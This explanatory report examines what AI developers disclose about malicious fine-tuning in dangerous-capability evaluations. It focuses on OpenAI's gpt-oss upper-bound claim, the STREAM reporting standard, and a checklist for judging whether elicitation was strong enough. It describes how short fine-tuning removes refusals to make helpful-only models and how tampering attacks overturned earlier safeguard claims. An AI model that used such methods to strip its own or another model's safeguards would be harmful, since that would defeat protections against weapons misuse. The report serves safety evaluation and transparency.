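# What AI developers disclose about fine-tuning in dangerous-capability tests, and whether outsiders can check it

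## What is an upper-bound claim, and why does its reporting matter?

Companies that build large AI models usually test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Some also give their own model extra training meant to make it as dangerous as possible, because a criminal group or hostile state that obtained the model could do the same. If the model still falls short of the level of danger that worries the company, the company may claim that later users will not get it past that level either. This is an upper-bound claim. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the best-documented example in August 2025 alongside gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download.

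An upper-bound claim is about future training runs by people the company doesn't know, but the evidence for it comes from a run that only the company saw. How well outsiders can judge the claim depends on what the company publishes about that run.

### Evaluations, thresholds and system cards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a field where its help could lead to severe harm. Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, so they use substitute tasks. In biology, they may give the model a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake, ask how to fix it, and compare its answers with those of scientists with doctorates. In cybersecurity, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver must exploit a planted weakness to recover hidden text. The result is normally the percentage of tasks solved. This is only a proxy, since a model might be good at spotting errors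 in a written procedure and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governed the gpt-oss release, defines two such levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, for instance, a model is High if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The Critical level covers new kinds of danger, for which OpenAI requires safeguards during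 development.

Crossing a threshold, or coming near one, has practical effects. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused a significant number of research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The definitions above date from April 2025, and OpenAI has since said that it will rewrite the policy.

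Dangerous-capability thresholds are written in words, so OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and makes an overall judgement, in which it can also consider how sound the testing was. Any statement that a model "stays below High" therefore depends on the committee's judgement as well as the test scores.

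The public learns of all this mainly through the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. The verdict can be short. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and found both models below High in every category, and then describes the evaluations. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card", explaining that other people would build the models into their own systems, but it serves the same purpose.

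### Elicitation and fine-tuning

The same model can score very differently depending on how hard the evaluator tries. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model's best performance on a test: careful prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, repeated attempts, extra training. OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate everything that the attacker it has in mind could extract from the model. This calls for the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, the best available supporting software and, if the company plans to release the weights, fine-tuning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades AI companies' safety policies, quotes another company's version of this principle, which is that evaluators should scale their effort to the attackers' resources in each scenario.

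Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during the original training. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of them, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. An attacker who fine-tunes the model starts from the finished weights and pays only to adjust them, which costs much less than the original training.

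There are two common ways to fine-tune a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts paired with good answers, from people or a stronger model, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to answer that way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers tried this on gpt-oss by having a more advanced internal model attempt hacking exercises and keeping only its successful attempts as training examples. This method can teach a model little that the examples do not contain.

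Reinforcement learning trains a model without worked answers. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Over many rounds, the model can find solutions that nobody wrote down for it. This method takes more to set up, because the trainer needs tasks that a machine can grade reliably, enough computing power for many attempts, and settings that keep the training from going wrong.

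Either method can be used to remove refusals or to teach skills, and much of the difficulty in reading system cards comes from confusing the two. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a short course of fine-tuning can undo this. When Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts, refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. The result is a helpful-only model, which will share whatever it already knows. Teaching skills means giving the model practice and data in the dangerous field itself, such as biology questions written by experts or a large set of hacking exercises.

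A single score may not show whether fine-tuning removed a model's refusals or added to its abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so a large part of any later gain would come only from removing the refusals. On the hacking tests, the released model never refused, so removing refusals could add nothing. This is why METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, asked the company to specify which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. A developer that tests only a helpful-only model measures the skills the model already had, but learns little about what an attacker with good data could add.

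### The upper-bound argument, step by step

The reasoning behind an upper-bound claim has three steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes its own model for dangerous tasks at least as hard, and as well, as a plausible attacker could.
2. The fine-tuned model stays below the capability threshold.
3. Therefore attackers who fine-tune the model will stay below the threshold too.

The attacker OpenAI considers plausible is a technically skilled group with strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect data in the harmful field, and a computing budget that Wallace and colleagues put, as an example, at seven figures in US dollars. The group could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI concluded that even with "robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack" the larger gpt-oss model did not reach the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.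 That conclusion describes OpenAI's own run, so it reassures the public only if other people's runs would do no better.

Let *s(r)* be the score a model reaches after a training run *r*, and *T* the threshold score. The developer wants to establish that *s(r)* is below *T* for every run an attacker could carry out, but it has measured this only for its own run *d*. That measurement supports the general claim only if no attacker's run would beat *d* by more than some margin *b*, and *s(d)* + *b* is still below *T*. A results table gives *s(d)*, and sometimes *T*, but no information about *b*, which depends on how good the developer's run was.

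OpenAI's policy treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may turn out to do, since techniques keep improving. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from AI Lab Watch, agrees that tests give a lower bound but objects that the whole purpose of running them is to get an upper bound. It proposes adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much the measured score would rise with better elicitation (the *b* in the notation above). OpenAI writes that it takes the uncertainty into account in its assessments, but the policy gives neither a buffer nor a method for setting one. The criticism seems right about the written policy, and it matters most for a model that scored just under a threshold. A model that scored far below would stay under the threshold with almost any sensible buffer.

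*b* is hard to estimate because a budget doesn't show whether a developer tried "as hard as an attacker could". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), number of steps and training algorithm, and that the contents of the training data have a large effect on how well it works. Trying every combination would be too expensive for anyone, and an expensive run on poorly chosen data may achieve less than a cheap one on good data. The developer knows which data it used, which settings it tried and abandoned, and why it stopped, but outsiders know only what it chose to report. Even insiders can be unsure whether they have reached the maximum. Wallace and colleagues concede that they "might undershoot maximum capability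 elicitation".

An upper-bound claim also covers only the attackers it describes. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the company had assumed, and gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases its version for others to build on. The claim could be false for people who use that version. It could also become outdated, because the developer does its run once, before release, with the methods available then, whereas attackers may return to the same weights years later with better methods.

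### Why a weak run and a strong run look alike

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 30 per cent on a test with a threshold of 50, and two developers each report 34 per cent after fine-tuning. The first hired specialists to write training data, tried a range of settings and continued until the score had been flat for a long time. The second made a single attempt with loosely related data and stopped while the score was still rising. Their system cards would report the same result, but the first developer's 34 is probably close to the highest score the model can reach, while the second's might have risen to 40 with another week of work, or to 55, which is above the threshold.

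Statistical error bars do not show whether the fine-tuning was strong enough. Wallace and colleagues print 95 per cent confidence intervals around their scores, which is good practice, but these intervals cover chance variation in the testing. If the training was weak, a larger test only measures the resulting score more precisely.

If a fine-tuned model passes the threshold, the developer has shown that the model can do so, however clumsy the training was, and a reader needs to know almost nothing about the run. A score below the threshold shows only that this run failed to get the model there, so the reader needs to know a good deal about the run before concluding anything about what other people's runs could achieve. Detail therefore matters most when the result is reassuring, which is also when the developer wants to release the model. A team can accidentally choose a poor learning rate,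 see the score barely move, and sincerely believe that it has found the model's limit. To tell that mistake from a real limit, an outsider would probably need to know details such as the data, the computing power and the reason for stopping.

### Open and closed models

The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot undo the release if its claim proves mistaken. OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither add safeguards to such a model nor revoke access once it is out, and Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over three million a month. The developer of a closed model, which users reach only through the company's own service, can withdraw or patch it, but a thief who copied the weights could fine-tune them as freely as any downloader. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models through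 their service, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used such access to tamper with models.

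## Which details would an outsider need to check the claim?

An outsider needs about ten facts to judge whether someone else's training run could beat the developer's. The developer could state most of them in a sentence each, and a published reporting standard already covers some of them.

### What the STREAM standard requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological capability. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The team includes people from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the policy institute GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

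- **Threat relevance** (three criteria): which attacker and weapon a test bears on, which scores would count as evidence, and a sample question.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring** (nine): how many questions there are, of what type, and who or what marks the answers.
- **Model elicitation** (three): which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and what it did to get the best performance.
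- **Model performance** (three): scores, uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline performance** (five): how human experts did on the same test, or why the developer has no such comparison.
- **Results interpretation** (five): what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how it expects performance to develop.

For each criterion, a grader awards half a point if the developer meets the minimum, a full point if the developer also supplies most of the remaining detail, and otherwise nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a system card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion. Reed, who co-wrote the standard, and two colleagues have since applied it to three system cards from spring 2025 (Reed, 2025).

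STREAM grades how tests are reported, not their quality, so a developer that fully describes a weak test earns full marks. Graders also count only what appears in a single document. OpenAI divided its account of gpt-oss between the model card and the paper by Wallace and colleagues, so a grader of the card would have to ignore anything that appears only in the paper. The rule makes sense for a standard meant to put all the evidence in one place, but someone checking an upper-bound claim can read both documents.

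The elicitation criteria matter most here. For model versions, a developer must at least identify which tested versions match the released model and which had reduced safeguards. If it tested only other versions, full credit requires an estimate of how their ability differs from the released model's. Earlier versions are often weaker, and helpful-only versions can be too. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI system card in which the version with safeguards did better than the one without them on two chemical and biological tests.

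The developer must list the safeguards it left on and state whether it tried to get around them. For full credit, it must also give some measure of how hard it tried, such as the time it spent, and of how much refusals affected the results. The measure of refusals is close to the breakdown of failures that METR asked OpenAI for.

The third elicitation criterion covers everything else the developer did to draw out the model's abilities, including fine-tuning. At the minimum level, the developer need only state that it used fine-tuning, as in "We fine-tuned the model for some of these evaluations". For full credit, the detailed summary in the standard's appendix requires the developer to "briefly describe the dataset and/or methods", but the main text requires a description of the dataset. Read literally, the appendix would accept "We fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning", while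 the main text would require something like "We fine-tuned the model on biology questions written by experts". A reader of either sentence still wouldn't know how many questions there were, how long the training lasted or why it ended.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that outsiders need enough detail to judge whether the elicitation was adequate, and they cite the point that "custom fine-tuning" alone is much less informative than the type of data and method. Yet their sample of exemplary elicitation reporting, which covers prompts, scientific databases and six researchers' work over eight weeks, includes no fine-tuning. Full credit requires "resource ceilings", but these limit how long the model may work on an answer during the test. None of the 28 criteria covers the computing power spent on training, the number of training steps, the search for good settings or the stopping rule.

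This is reasonable for the standard's purpose. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), where fine-tuning is optional, and the team tried to avoid burdening companies or making them reveal proprietary methods. An upper-bound claim is different because the fine-tuning run is the main evidence for it.

STREAM has one requirement that bears directly on such claims. If a developer plans to release a model's weights, it must state how performance might improve over the next 12 to 24 months as elicitation techniques develop, and what this would mean for its risk thresholds. This comes close to requiring an estimate of *b*, the margin by which somebody else's run might beat the developer's own, though a qualitative statement is enough.

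*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a newer and broader scheme, has a similar gap. It reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and builds a reporting framework that includes held-out sets, contamination of training data and advance registration of plans. But the cards themselves leave out decisions such as pilot runs and advance commitments, because evaluators seldom publish them and compulsory fields that nobody can fill have discouraged people from using earlier schemes. In a database of more than 100,000 results, 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the maximum length of an answer. Where both had reported, developers' reports were less complete than those of outside evaluators. Settings like these are hardly trade secrets, so habit probably explains much of the omission.

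### Ten details

The table adds to STREAM the details an outsider would need to check an upper-bound claim. The sample sentences come from an invented developer's system card, and each would be enough for its item.

| Detail | A sufficient sentence | STREAM's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | "We started from the same weights that we released on 1 June." | Yes, at the minimum level |
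| Training method | "We removed refusals with a short supervised stage, then trained all the weights by reinforcement learning." | For full credit, method or data |
| Data | "We trained on 12,000 questions that 30 biologists wrote for us, after deleting 140 that resembled test questions." | For full credit, a brief description and any check for overlap; no number of examples |
| Compute | "The reported run used 9,000 H100-hours, and all our attempts together used 60,000." | None |
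| Search over settings | "We tried 24 combinations of learning rate, batch size and data mix, and list every result." | Only the results of major variations in the test conditions |
| Number of runs | "We trained three times with different random seeds, and the models scored 31, 33 and 36 per cent." | Number of test runs only |
| Stopping rule | "We stopped when doubling the number of steps raised the held-out score by less than 3 points." | None |
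| Held-out test | "We used 2,000 unseen questions to decide when to stop, and a separate set of 500, once, for the final score." | None |
| Learning curve | "The graph plots the held-out score, from 0 to 100 per cent, against training steps, from 0 to 16,000." | None |
| Threshold fixed in advance | "Before training began, we filed a threshold of 50 per cent with an outside body." | For full credit, when the developer set it |

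### What the developer trained, and on what data

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in its training. If the developer fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint than the one it released, a low score may reflect a weaker starting point. Readers would have no reason to suspect this if both checkpoints had the same model name.

A reader can tell from the training method whether the developer only removed refusals or also taught the model skills. If the system card just uses the word "fine-tuned", a reader may assume the developer taught skills when it only removed refusals.

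Data may be the hardest part for an attacker to get right. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the difficulty of getting good training data holds attackers back. If it does, a developer that used whatever data was at hand skipped the step a determined attacker would work on hardest. Readers can judge this partly from the number of examples, because a few hundred questions are unlikely to teach what tens of thousands might.

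A developer should report whether the training data contained copies of test questions and how closely the training tasks resembled the test. If copies get into the training data, the model can score well from memory, which exaggerates its ability. For a claim that a model is not very dangerous, that error is at least on the cautious side. It is more worrying if the training tasks have little to do with what the test measures, because the score then barely rises and the test can understate the model's ability. A check for copied questions does not detect this second problem, so outsiders also need a description of the training tasks.

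### How hard the developer tried

Compute is the amount of calculation the training used. Without a figure for it, a reader cannot tell a serious attempt from a quick one. Researchers have not agreed on a unit. Casper and colleagues list several measures in use, including tokens (the word fragments a model processes), steps (updates to the model's weights, each made after a batch of examples), computing power and effort. They also write that no standard procedure exists for testing how a model responds to tampering.

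To compare a result reported in examples with one reported in steps, an outsider needs the batch size, which is the number of examples per step. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a safeguard often report that it survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but even the best safeguards fail after several hundred steps when other people attack them. If each step uses 16 examples, 10,000 examples amount to only 625 steps, and the two findings might roughly agree.

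In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give a much fuller account of their fine-tuning. They trained fairly small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on data from which they had removed text on dangerous biology topics. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about those topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in two passes over the data. They did this four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and they plot the average and spread of the four runs. They also report that they tried mixing in harmless text, which did not make the attack stronger, and dropped it.

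The team also publishes the batch size and the length of text per example, so a reader can check its numbers against each other. Dividing the total tokens by the tokens per step gives about 9,300 steps, which fits the reported "up to 10,000". The training time is less clear, because the reported figure of about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips could cover one run or all four. The total might therefore be 34 chip-hours or 136. Either would cost a tiny fraction of the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined for an attacker. These details let a reader see that the finding covers only attacks up to that size. Because the team released the models, a sceptic can test whether the finding holds under longer training.

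Casper and colleagues contrast the success of this filtering with gpt-oss, where Wallace and colleagues found that removing data had little effect. The results might differ because of how much data each team removed, or how they removed it. Casper and colleagues write that precise comparisons are difficult because system cards often omit the amount of data filtered and the computing power used to filter it.

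A reader also needs to know how widely the developer searched for good training settings. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that repeating an attack with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of a run), learning-rate schedule or dataset overturned the original conclusions about two safeguards. Those experiments tested whether safeguards hold, and settings may matter more or less when a model is learning a new skill. Still, the inventors of the safeguards had in effect made an upper-bound claim from their own runs, and other people's runs proved it wrong.

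A published score is more likely to understate a model's capability if the developer tried many fine-tuning settings and reported only one result. For full credit, STREAM requires a developer to confirm whether the score it reports is the highest it obtained under any test condition. Making the same statement about fine-tuning would take almost no effort and would show whether a better result went unpublished.

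STREAM's criterion on uncertainty covers repeated tests of one fine-tuned model, but outsiders also need results from repeated training runs, because a second run with another random seed might have produced a better model. Attackers can train several models and keep the best, so the average score across runs understates the capability they would have. If scores are normally distributed, the best of four runs will on average score about one standard deviation above the mean. A developer should therefore publish every run's score, or at least the highest.

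### When and why the developer stopped

A stopping rule determines when a training run ends. The developer might fix the number of steps beforehand, or stop when the money runs out or the score levels off. Unless the developer discloses the rule, a reader cannot tell whether the run ended because of a release date while the model was still improving.

*A Few Steps Further* borrows a useful test from research on attacks against machine-learning systems. The test plots an attack's success against its length to check that doubling the length doesn't increase success, because few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds but not 1,000. The same check suits fine-tuning, where the attacker alone decides how long to continue. A developer that doubled the training and saw almost no improvement has much better evidence of a limit than one that stopped because it ran out of time.

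The developer needs held-out questions both to decide when to stop fine-tuning and to measure the final result. Using the same questions for both tends to inflate the score, because the developer will have stopped when the model happened to do well on them. The questions also have to measure the intended capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on a widely used biology test with four options per question scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question. On a test with such flaws, a rising score during fine-tuning may mean only that the model has learned to choose long answers, and a flat score may mean that it was choosing them from the start.

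A learning curve plots the held-out score over the course of training. It lets a reader check whether the score levelled off as the developer says, but only if the axes show their scales. Without scales, a flat stretch could cover 100 steps or 100,000, and a gentle slope could be a rise of one percentage point or twenty. The same scales let a reader apply the doubling test. If the score rose from 30 per cent at 8,000 steps to 36 per cent at 16,000, the developer stopped too soon, whatever its stopping rule.

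The threshold belongs on the list because a developer that sees the score first can choose a threshold above it, perhaps sincerely. Suppose the model scores 48 per cent and the company then decides that real danger begins at 60. An outsider who sees only the final document cannot tell whether the company chose 60 after the test or a year earlier. For full credit, STREAM requires developers to explain why they chose a particular score and whether they chose it before or after the test. Another criterion covers whether they registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, what would have led them to a higher risk rating. If the threshold is sensitive, an independent body could confirm that it received the threshold before the test.

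### A worked example of stopping too early

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a model and, every 1,000 steps, tests it once on each of 40 held-out tasks. It stops training as soon as the score does not rise from one check to the next. At step 2,000 the model's true success rate is 20 per cent, meaning it would solve one in five over a very large number of tasks.

With only 40 attempts, the measured score will often miss the true rate. If the model has the same chance on every task, the standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is

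√(0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 percentage points. Scores anywhere from 14 to 26 per cent would be unremarkable.

Suppose another 1,000 steps raise the true rate to 25 per cent, which means two more solved tasks on average. The developer is comparing two uncertain scores, and the standard error of their difference is about 9 points, nearly twice the gain. In roughly one case in three, the model will score no higher at step 3,000 than at step 2,000, and the developer will stop a run that was working. The same mistake can happen at every later check, so if a model needs several such gains to reach the threshold, the developer may well stop training before it gets there.

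More attempts would help a great deal. With ten attempts per task, the standard error of the difference falls to about 3 points and the chance of missing the gain to about one in twenty. (If some tasks are easy for the model and others hopeless, scores vary less from check to check than these figures suggest, but then a set of only 40 tasks may contain few on which it could show improvement.)

Suppose the run did end at step 3,000, with a score of 20 per cent against a threshold of 40 per cent. The developer might write in the system card: "We fine-tuned the model until its performance stopped improving. It scored 20 per cent, well below our threshold." Both sentences would be true, but a reader would probably conclude from them that the model had reached its limit far below the threshold.

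If the developer also disclosed the stopping rule and the size of the held-out set, the reader could do the calculation above and see that the levelling-off might be due to chance. They would still not know whether the run had lasted 3,000 steps or 300,000, and a chance dip would matter less late in a long run. If the developer instead disclosed the step count and the cost, say 3,000 steps and $6,000 of computing, the reader would know that the run was short and that an attacker with a million dollars could spend over 150 times as much. But the reader might still trust the developer's word that the score had stopped rising, and so conclude that spending more would not raise it.

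With all three details, the reader can see that the developer stopped a short, cheap run because of a check that misses real gains a third of the time. The model's limit may still be 20 per cent, but the run gives little reason to think so. An outsider would be right to ask the developer to continue training before claiming an upper bound.

Another developer might report the same 20 per cent after 16,000 steps and $500,000 of computing, with 2,000 held-out questions and a gain of less than one point between step 8,000 and step 16,000. The reader could then be fairly confident that more training with the same data and settings would achieve little. An attacker would need better data or a better method to improve much on 20 per cent, and the reader would have to judge how likely that is from what the developer disclosed about its data and its search over settings.

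## What did OpenAI publish about the fine-tuning of gpt-oss?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published two accounts of the fine-tuning. The fuller one is the paper by Wallace and colleagues, which later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a shorter version and gives the company's official conclusion. Together they describe the kind of training OpenAI did, the kind of data it used and the results, but include almost nothing about how much training it did.

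### The assumed attacker and the starting model

OpenAI calls its method malicious fine-tuning, or MFT. It imitates the well-funded attacker described earlier, who has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. Assuming an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the computing used to train the original model. The budget is the attacker's, and Wallace and colleagues do not say what their own runs cost.

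OpenAI asked how easily others could apply stronger elicitation methods once the model was released, which depends partly on cost. After outside feedback, OpenAI added its assumptions about attackers with fewer resources to the paper, but in the model card it left cost estimates for later work.

The team fine-tuned only the larger and more capable of the two models, starting from a near-final checkpoint instead of the released weights. They describe the checkpoint and the released model as similar in ability, but warn that scores in the paper and the model card are not exactly comparable. They publish no direct comparison of the two versions, though a large difference seems unlikely so late in training.

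Wallace and colleagues did no skills training in AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI's policy covers, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. They argue that gpt-oss was far from the High level in this area, and that a little more training would not close the gap because the model had already practised many software and research tasks. Their argument is plausible, but fine-tuning runs support the upper-bound claim only in biology and cybersecurity.

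In both areas, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with the same internal software it uses to train its own reasoning models. The team kept gpt-oss on its highest reasoning setting throughout. They expected it to improve in the chosen areas without changing dramatically in general ability, since it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before release.

### What the model trained on

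For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI had found in earlier work that browsing raises biology scores substantially. The training data came from several places:

- public collections of biology and chemistry questions, which the paper names;
- internal question sets, including one on practical laboratory know-how that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy;
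- laboratory procedures from the internet into which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find;
- browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research tool;
- the data for removing refusals.

The team included procedures with inserted mistakes because its first experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues add that assembling some of these datasets takes more expertise than a novice would have, so the run helps to bound what a novice could achieve. That argument is fair for novices, but it applies less well to the attacker they describe, who can collect data in the harmful field.

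OpenAI gives no sizes for any of the biology sets and no proportions for the mixture. It also does not report checking for overlap between the Gryphon training set and a test of practical know-how that it made with Gryphon. OpenAI calls that test uncontaminated because it is unpublished, which rules out leaks from the internet but not from OpenAI's own training data. Any overlap would have raised the score, so the omission is not very worrying for a claim that the model's capabilities are limited.

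The cybersecurity data is much better documented. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school, college-level and uncategorised sets, and a chart breaks them down by type. It worked in an isolated computing environment with standard security-testing tools and could browse the web. To stop it from finding published solutions, the team had o3 list the websites that carried them and blocked those sites. The team also blocked pages that contained a challenge's hidden text or, in most cases, its name, and saw no cheating.

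For the cyber run, the team also kept two sets of challenges out of training. One was Cybench, a public benchmark, minus a few challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They used it for early stopping, which means relying on the score on questions outside the training set to decide when to end the run or which checkpoint to keep. The other was a set of professional-level challenges, which they saved for the final test. An outsider would still want to know how many Cybench challenges remained, how often the team checked the score and what pattern made them stop, since noisy checks on a small set could have ended the run too early.

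### The ten details, item by item

The table applies the ten details from the previous section to the two runs, using everything in the paper and the card.

| Detail | Biology run | Cybersecurity run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Partly stated: near-final, "similar" ability | Partly stated: the same |
| Training method | Stated: reinforcement learning with a browser, including removal of refusals | Stated: reinforcement learning with a terminal and a browser |
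| Data | Partly stated: types and many sources, no sizes | Stated: 264 challenges, with a breakdown by type |
| Compute | Not stated | Not stated |
| Search over settings | Not stated | Not stated, though the results of some other methods are |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stopping rule | Not stated | Partly stated: early stopping, no criterion |
| Held-out test | Partly stated: separate final tests, no set for deciding when to stop | Stated: Cybench for stopping, professional challenges for the final score |
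| Learning curve | Partly stated: one test, no numbers on the axis for steps | Not stated for the main run |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Partly stated: a score for one test, no date | Not stated |

OpenAI's documents describe the fine-tuning settings only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues mention "mild hyperparameter tuning" (adjusting settings such as the learning rate) when they removed the model's refusals. In the model card, OpenAI writes that the team agreed on the best settings with internal researchers and changed them when necessary. This probably improved the run, since those researchers train such models professionally, but outsiders cannot tell how many settings the team tried or whether any trial did better than the run in the paper.

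The learning curve for biology doesn't show how long the run was, because its horizontal axis has no numbers. According to the caption, the axis is linear in the number of training steps. The curve also plots scores on the test where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so much of the rise comes from the model no longer refusing. A curve for the procedure-debugging tests would have been more informative, because the model did not refuse those questions and still scored well below the experts. Readers could have seen whether it was still improving when the run ended.

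The two documents contain only one biology threshold, a score of 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench, a test that OpenAI created for this study. Only the top fifth of human experts exceeded that score. OpenAI lists the test among the changes it made after outside feedback, so it must have set the threshold after the project began, though perhaps before it saw the final scores. OpenAI later told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it registered them.

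### How the fine-tuned model scored in biology

The team used four main tests. The first has multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find outside the field. The second asks for long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat, which another model marks. ProtocolQA asks how to fix published laboratory procedures that contain an error. TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that scientists wrote from their own work and that are not available online.

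The scores below are percentages from Wallace and colleagues, with some of the expert figures from OpenAI's card. The gpt-oss rows show what each addition contributed.

| | Practical know-how | Threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
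| Refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Best rival open model, not fine-tuned | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Human experts | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | about 20 | 42 (median), 54 (80th percentile) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The fine-tuned model did far better than the experts on the threat questions and beat most of them on practical know-how, but it did worse than they did on both debugging tests. OpenAI describes the experts' 54 per cent on ProtocolQA as a consensus score in the card and as an 80th percentile in the paper. In the card, OpenAI gives two reasons for reassurance about biology: the debugging results, and the fact that gpt-oss reads only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing things.

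The third and fourth rows show that training on biology data, the part of the run that imitates an attacker with expert material, added 0.3 to 4.6 points. On ProtocolQA, the whole procedure raised the released model's score by only 1.7 points, even though the team had built a training set for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing.

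The extra training may have added so little because gpt-oss was already close to the most that such training can teach it, or because the team had too little data or stopped too soon. The team did not publish the sizes of the datasets, the number of training steps or a curve with numbered axes, which would help readers begin to tell these explanations apart. Wallace and colleagues call the data "relatively small-scale", which is some reason to take seriously the possibility that they had too little.

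The scores still give some support to OpenAI's conclusion. On TroubleshootingBench, the whole procedure raised the model's score by 2.7 points, from 23.0 to 25.7. Someone else starting from the same released model would need a gain of 13.4 points, about five times as large, to reach the published threshold. The fine-tuned model was 10.7 points short of that threshold, so the margin *b* from the first section would have to be at least that large. These numbers are rough, because the test has only 52 questions and 12 experts set the baseline. If the model answered each question once, chance alone would typically move its score by about 6 points.

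The comparison with o3 serves as a second, indirect threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below High too. On the debugging tests the fine-tuned gpt-oss trailed o3 by 11.0 and 6.5 points. On the other two the difference was about one point or less, too small to mean anything. (In the text, Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on practical know-how, but the plotted scores put it one point behind, and the card has o3 in first place.)

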